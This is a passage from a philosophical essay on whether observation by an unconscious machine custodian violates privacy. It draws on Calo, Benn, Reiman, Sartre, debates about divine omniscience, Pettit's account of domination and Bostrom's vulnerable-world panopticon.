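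The ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, argues in a commentary that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters mainly because it affects how much useful information he flags or keeps. If that is right, a more intelligent custodian would be no more intrusive, because it would never flag anything for anyone. But this argument leaves out people who do not want a stranger to understand them.

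### Machines that only seem to be company

The legal scholar Ryan Calo thinks machines can threaten privacy even if they understand and record nothing. In *People Can Be So Fake* (2010), he draws on research about how people respond to computers as social actors, and argues that people need some time when they feel alone. Companies that put machines with faces or voices into homes and cars could therefore take away people's solitude without collecting any information about them.

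This argument holds even if the machine has no mind, but only if the machine has a lasting effect on people. The evidence for such an effect is mixed. Pictures of eyes have at most a small effect, and the effect of Chris, the virtual man in the anagram experiment, wore off within minutes. People also often choose to have a voice in the room, as when they turn on the radio, and nobody wrongs them by supplying it. Calo's argument is stronger when someone else installs the machine, or when people can't turn it off.

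He also identifies a danger different from the one in Posner's article. A talking robot with no memory might disturb the singing man's solitude, while a silent program that recorded every note would leave him feeling alone.

### Respect for someone who chooses

Stanley Benn's argument in *Privacy, Freedom, and Respect for Persons* (1971) does not depend on leaks or on any later harm. He thinks of a person as a chooser, someone who tries to steer his own course through the world. A hidden observer spoils that attempt:

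1. To respect a person is to take account of his attempts to choose for his own reasons.
2. A person's choices depend on what he believes about his situation, including whether anyone is watching.
3. Someone who secretly watches him makes that belief false, for reasons that are not his.
4. So secret observation fails to respect him, even if it does him no other harm.

This explains what is wrong with the perfect voyeur. Whether it applies to a hidden program depends on what the man cares about. The program doesn't make his belief false if he sings only because he thinks no person can hear him, but it does if he also sings because he thinks nothing is recording him. Whoever hid the program can't assume that he wouldn't mind, and not asking him would be disrespectful. So Benn's argument doesn't need a conscious observer, but it does seem to need someone responsible for the observation.

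Benn's objection to secret observation, that it deceives people, does not apply in the same way to a custodian they know about. He also objected to open observation that someone does not want, because it makes the person see what he is doing through another's eyes. A custodian that has no opinion of him gives him no such view, although he might imagine one. Telling him that he had to live with the custodian whether he liked it or not would be more clearly disrespectful.

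### Owning oneself

Jeffrey Reiman's *Driving to the Panopticon* (1995) is about road systems that would track every car. He argues that privacy is partly a social practice through which people learn that their lives belong to them. When neighbours knock, look away or don't ask certain questions, they treat a person as the owner of his body and thoughts. If everything about him were open to inspection, he might stop thinking of them as his own.

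Reiman defines privacy by what other people can't find out or experience, which seems to require human observers. But his argument about ownership also applies to machines, because a society could stop recognising limits on what it may record even if machines did all the recording. The argument's weakness is that it relies partly on a psychological prediction, which Reiman had no experiment to support. People might also get the recognition they need from each other, so if the man's neighbours still knock, he may regard the custodian as part of the building.

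Reiman also argues that observation changes the act itself. People who know somebody is watching add the observer's point of view to their own, so they can no longer do quite what they would have done alone. This seems true of singing to oneself, but it applies less clearly when the observer is a machine with no point of view, unless the singer supplies one by imagining how the recording would sound to a person.

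### Sartre's keyhole

For Jean-Paul Sartre, the harm of being watched comes from another consciousness. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he describes a man looking through a keyhole out of jealousy, too absorbed in the scene to think about himself. Then the man hears footsteps in the corridor, realises that somebody sees him, and feels ashamed. He is now also an object in somebody else's world, a man caught spying, and he can't control what that person makes of him.

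Sartre's argument requires a conscious observer, because a person can be an object only for a subject, and a camera that nobody monitors is not a subject. But people can feel looked at even when no observer is there. Sartre writes that a rustle in the bushes or a farmhouse on a hill can cause this feeling. He also describes a man looking through a keyhole who hears footsteps, finds the corridor empty, and may still feel exposed, because the false alarm has reminded him that other people exist and could see him.

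So a custodian without consciousness could not turn anyone into an object in Sartre's sense, though it might remind people of those who could. If it were conscious, its promise not to judge would not help much, because the man at the keyhole becomes an object as soon as somebody sees him, before that person decides whether to condemn him. On this account, whether the custodian is conscious matters more than whether it has opinions, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

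### God and privacy

Believers have long thought about an observer who sees everything and doesn't gossip. In traditional theism, God knows every private detail of every life, although, as Davison adds with relief, God does not directly reveal them to other people. Taliaferro (1989), in *Does God Violate Your Right To Privacy?*, put the problem in his title. Five years earlier, Douglas Lackey had argued in *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy* that the answer was yes:

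1. People have a right to moral autonomy, even against God.
2. That right gives them a right to privacy.
3. So if God exists and persists in knowing everything, God violates a human right without justification.

Lackey added that a God who chose not to know some things could not be the perfect and final judge of everything. Margaret Falls-Corbitt and F. Michael McLain (1992) nevertheless argued that God does choose not to know some things. According to Davison, they thought that people become close by choosing to reveal themselves and can't learn to deserve trust if someone is always checking on them. They also thought that people need to consider even repugnant ideas in private, and that someone whose every thought had an audience might stop feeling that his thoughts were his own.

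Davison replies that people can confess something the listener already knows, as children do when their parents have found them out. He thinks trust requires giving up control but doesn't require ignorance. For example, he could trust his five-year-old nephew not to eat the candy on the table even if he knew the boy would eat it. He also thinks that believing God knows his thoughts would make him feel more responsible for them.

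His reply about repugnant ideas is less convincing. He says people can still think the unthinkable in front of God, and that it isn't enough for his opponents to show that privacy would make this easier. But small difficulties can matter. If some people avoid reading about terrorism because a government might notice, others might avoid a dangerous thought because God would notice it.

Davison's main objection is that God can't choose not to know. According to traditional theists, God keeps the world in existence from moment to moment and so is present everywhere. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so God has no duty to look away. Elliott and Soifer (2017), in *Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state*, likewise argue that God has a defensible excuse for constant observation. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, denies that God and a moral right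 to privacy conflict. *On Being Known* (2020) is sympathetic to both Davison and his opponents but argues that neither side grasps the depth of a person's relationship with God.

Davison's excuse does not apply to a machine, because its designers could leave it out of the bedroom or let people turn it off. Davison also asks how God could avoid knowing private things without first knowing which things were private. A machine that watched less constantly could avoid most of that problem by letting people tell it when to stop listening. It would also avoid Lackey's problem of the final judge, because it would not have to judge anyone.

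The analogy fails in other ways too. Theists believe that God is perfectly good by nature, whereas people would have to find out whether a custodian was good, and might discover too late that it wasn't. Many believers also want God to know and judge them because they think God loves them, but the definition of a custodian doesn't require it to love or judge anyone.

Consent also differs. C. S. Lewis, whom Davison quotes, wrote that people can't choose whether God knows them but can assent to being known, and that by assenting they treat themselves as persons instead of things. A man might accept his custodian in a similar spirit. But Lewis was describing how a believer can respond to something unavoidable, not how an observer gets permission. If the custodian's makers had denied the man the power to refuse, his later acceptance would not excuse them.

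### Power that nobody uses

The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to object to an observer even if it is kind, discreet and never mistaken. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people lack freedom when they are exposed to someone else's unchecked power. A slave with a gentle master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. The argument applies to a custodian as follows:

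1. A person is dominated if another agent can interfere in his choices at will, without an effective check.
2. A custodian that sees everything a man does and supplies everything he needs can interfere in this way, unless something prevents it.
3. So without such a check, it dominates him, even if it never interferes.

Observation lets the custodian use its power more precisely. A provider that can't see who disobeys can only threaten everyone, but one that sees everything can reward or punish one man for one song. Véliz also describes imposing surveillance on someone as an act of domination.

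Domination requires an agent, but the agent need not be conscious. Pettit allows that groups can dominate people, and a company can control an employee's life without having feelings. A camera is not an agent in this sense, but an artificial custodian that decides how to help people probably is. If the custodian is only a tool, whoever can reprogram it has the power.

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, object that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is possible. If a custodian were almost certain never to interfere, they would say the man had lost very little. This is a good objection where people have strong evidence about what the custodian will do, but that evidence is hard to get when the custodian tells no one what it sees.

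Secrecy and accountability therefore conflict. An auditor who read the man's records could check whether the custodian had treated him fairly, but would also learn his secrets. Engineers might instead test the software on invented people, or the man might inspect his own records. Neither would protect him as well as being able to switch the custodian off and get food and heating elsewhere.

### Screening everyone to prevent a catastrophe

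The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described what automated observation of a whole population could look like. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, someone might discover an easy way to make a nuclear weapon at home. If even a few people would use it, governments might be able to prevent disaster only by watching everyone.

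Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and, if it detects suspicious activity, sends the video to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a team to stop them. The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. The officers are also monitored to prevent abuse. Bostrom offers this as an illustration, and warns that such powers could also support a tyranny. His case for developing this capability depends on how likely we are to invent a technology that destroys civilization by default, which nobody knows.

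On Posner's view, a wearer whose video never reached an officer would have lost no privacy. But few people might go their whole lives without an officer seeing their video. Suppose the software wrongly flagged an innocent person on one day in 10,000. With eight billion wearers, officers would receive videos of about 800,000 innocent people every day. If the mistakes fell at random, each person would have a 3.6% chance of being seen by an officer in a given year and about a 67% chance over 30 years.

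On Pettit's view, all eight billion people would be subject to the officers' power from the first day, and who could overrule or dismiss the officers would matter more than how many videos they watched. If software replaced the officers, fewer strangers would see into people's homes. But the software would have to stop people itself, and a chemistry teacher it mistook for a bomb-maker would have nobody to explain himself to.
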